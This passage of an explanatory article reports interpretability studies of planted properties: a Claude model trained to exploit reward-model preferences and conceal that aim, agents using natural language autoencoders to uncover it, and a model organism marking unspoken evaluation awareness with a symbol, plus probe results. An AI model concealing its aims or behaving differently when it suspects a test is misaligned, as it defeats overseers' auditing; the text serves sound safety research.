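The planted answers so far were small programs, but the hidden property people worry about most in a language model is an aim that it conceals. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to hide its aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how researchers planted the same aim in Claude Haiku 3.5. The first stage used invented documents about a fake Oxford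 research paper. According to the fake paper, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as for recipes that contain chocolate and against advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to satisfy 47 of these preferences in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so.

Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find out what was wrong with their model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the planted aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Access to the training data makes the task much easier, because anyone who finds the fake paper there has almost found the answer.

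In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the task to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the earlier study. The agent had different combinations of tools in different runs. Some included natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. To succeed, the agent's report had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models, not just list the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that without the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

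Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. For example, they had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the errors of reward models. Earlier agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text. The new natural language autoencoder wasn't trained on those documents either, but it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from them. Researchers could start an autoencoder this way from any model they can copy.

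An agent that finds the aim one time in seven or eight could still be useful, because ten independent runs would include at least one success about three quarters of the time. But if the model's aim were unknown, nobody could tell which reports were right without further evidence. Knowing the answer also gave the researchers some help. They chose a layer where earlier work had located the model's representation of reward-model errors. The output from autoencoders at a later layer mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems fair but probably raised the scores of agents with an autoencoder.

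When agents could search only the text from the first stage, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fake paper almost immediately, so the autoencoder made no difference. A real aim might not have a document that describes it. Anthropic calls the experiment a toy model and interprets the results cautiously.

### A marker for unspoken suspicion

Unlike a planted aim, which is the same in every conversation, a model's suspicion that it is being tested can vary from prompt to prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026), Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues tried to make this suspicion visible. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training taught the model to use the symbol without mentioning tests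 in its reasoning. The symbol then serves as a label for each prompt.

The model used the symbol far more often when its instructions described the conversation as an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5.0% of answers to 94.3%. When the instructions said the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate was below 1% on every set of prompts tested.

Donnelly and colleagues used the symbol to compare three kinds of method. They tried ten linear probes, some based on prompts that describe a test and others on reasoning that mentions one. They also tried 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which estimates from an activation which words the model is inclined to produce, and checked those words for any about evaluation. They asked activation oracles whether the model believed it was in a test or in real use. They fitted or built every method on the original model,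 so none could learn what the symbol meant. The table shows the best version of each method just before the model starts to reason. The scores are AUROCs for predicting from the activations whether the symbol will appear, where 0.5 is chance.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations (WildChat) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
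| Prompts with varied signs of a test (EvalAwareBench) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Prompts meant to trigger suspicion (Triggers) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method worked reliably, and on the last set of prompts none did noticeably better than guessing. The medians may also be too favourable, because they come from the best of many versions. All the reasoning problems began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A method could therefore score well on these problems by detecting the wording. Without these problems, the medians would be 0.527, 0.657 and 0.562.

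Adding one probe's direction to the model's activations raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. But as a detector, the same direction had a median of 0.485. It could be used to change the model's behaviour but not to detect when the model would behave that way without steering, much like the direction that changed Llama's sums by ten.

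However, the symbol may not be a good label for suspicion. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as looking like test questions (a correlation of 0.42), but not on those where the model had said that someone intended to evaluate it (−0.09). Nearly all answers to MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, contained the symbol, while answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench rarely did. A method that correctly detected suspicion about a harmful request would therefore often get a lower score. The model relies on obvious signs of a test, so Donnelly and colleagues consider it an easy case, but the mismatch between label and suspicion may make the task harder.

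### Do the results carry over?

The main objection to planted answers is that they may be simpler than properties that arise in ordinary training, or stored differently in the network. Each network in *InterpBench* performs only one small task, unlike a language model. The hidden aim came from many documents on one subject, which may have given the model an unusually distinct concept of it. How researchers plant a property also affects the results. With the "Bob" models, the best truth probe did somewhat worse when the extra training changed all the weights.

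Gupta and colleagues reply that their benchmark is a useful minimum standard, because a method that can't find the circuit in a small network won't find one in a leading language model. This is convincing if the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the method. The very small gradients in their networks, and the symbol that may not mean suspicion, show that planting can also create difficulties that ordinary networks don't have. Researchers should check that the network contained the answer before counting a failure against a method. For the model with the symbol, they could train a probe on the symbol itself. If that probe succeeded, the other methods missed information that was available. If it failed too, the model might not have formed a suspicion by that point.

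There is little direct evidence on whether methods that succeed on planted networks also succeed on ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on some of the same tasks and applied ACDC to them, as well as to their own networks and the compiled ones. They then disabled the components that ACDC had rejected and measured how accurate each network remained. In 11 tasks, the results for the ordinary networks were closer to those for their own networks than to those for the compiled ones. ACDC therefore behaves similarly on planted and ordinary networks of this size, but nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary ones, so its answers there could still be wrong.

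For language models, the best evidence is a single case. Natural language autoencoders sometimes found the planted aim, and they also helped researchers trace Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected switches into Russian to faulty training data that nobody had planted. Researchers could confirm both findings because they had the training data that caused the behaviour. An aim that developed gradually from rewards might leave no such data to check.
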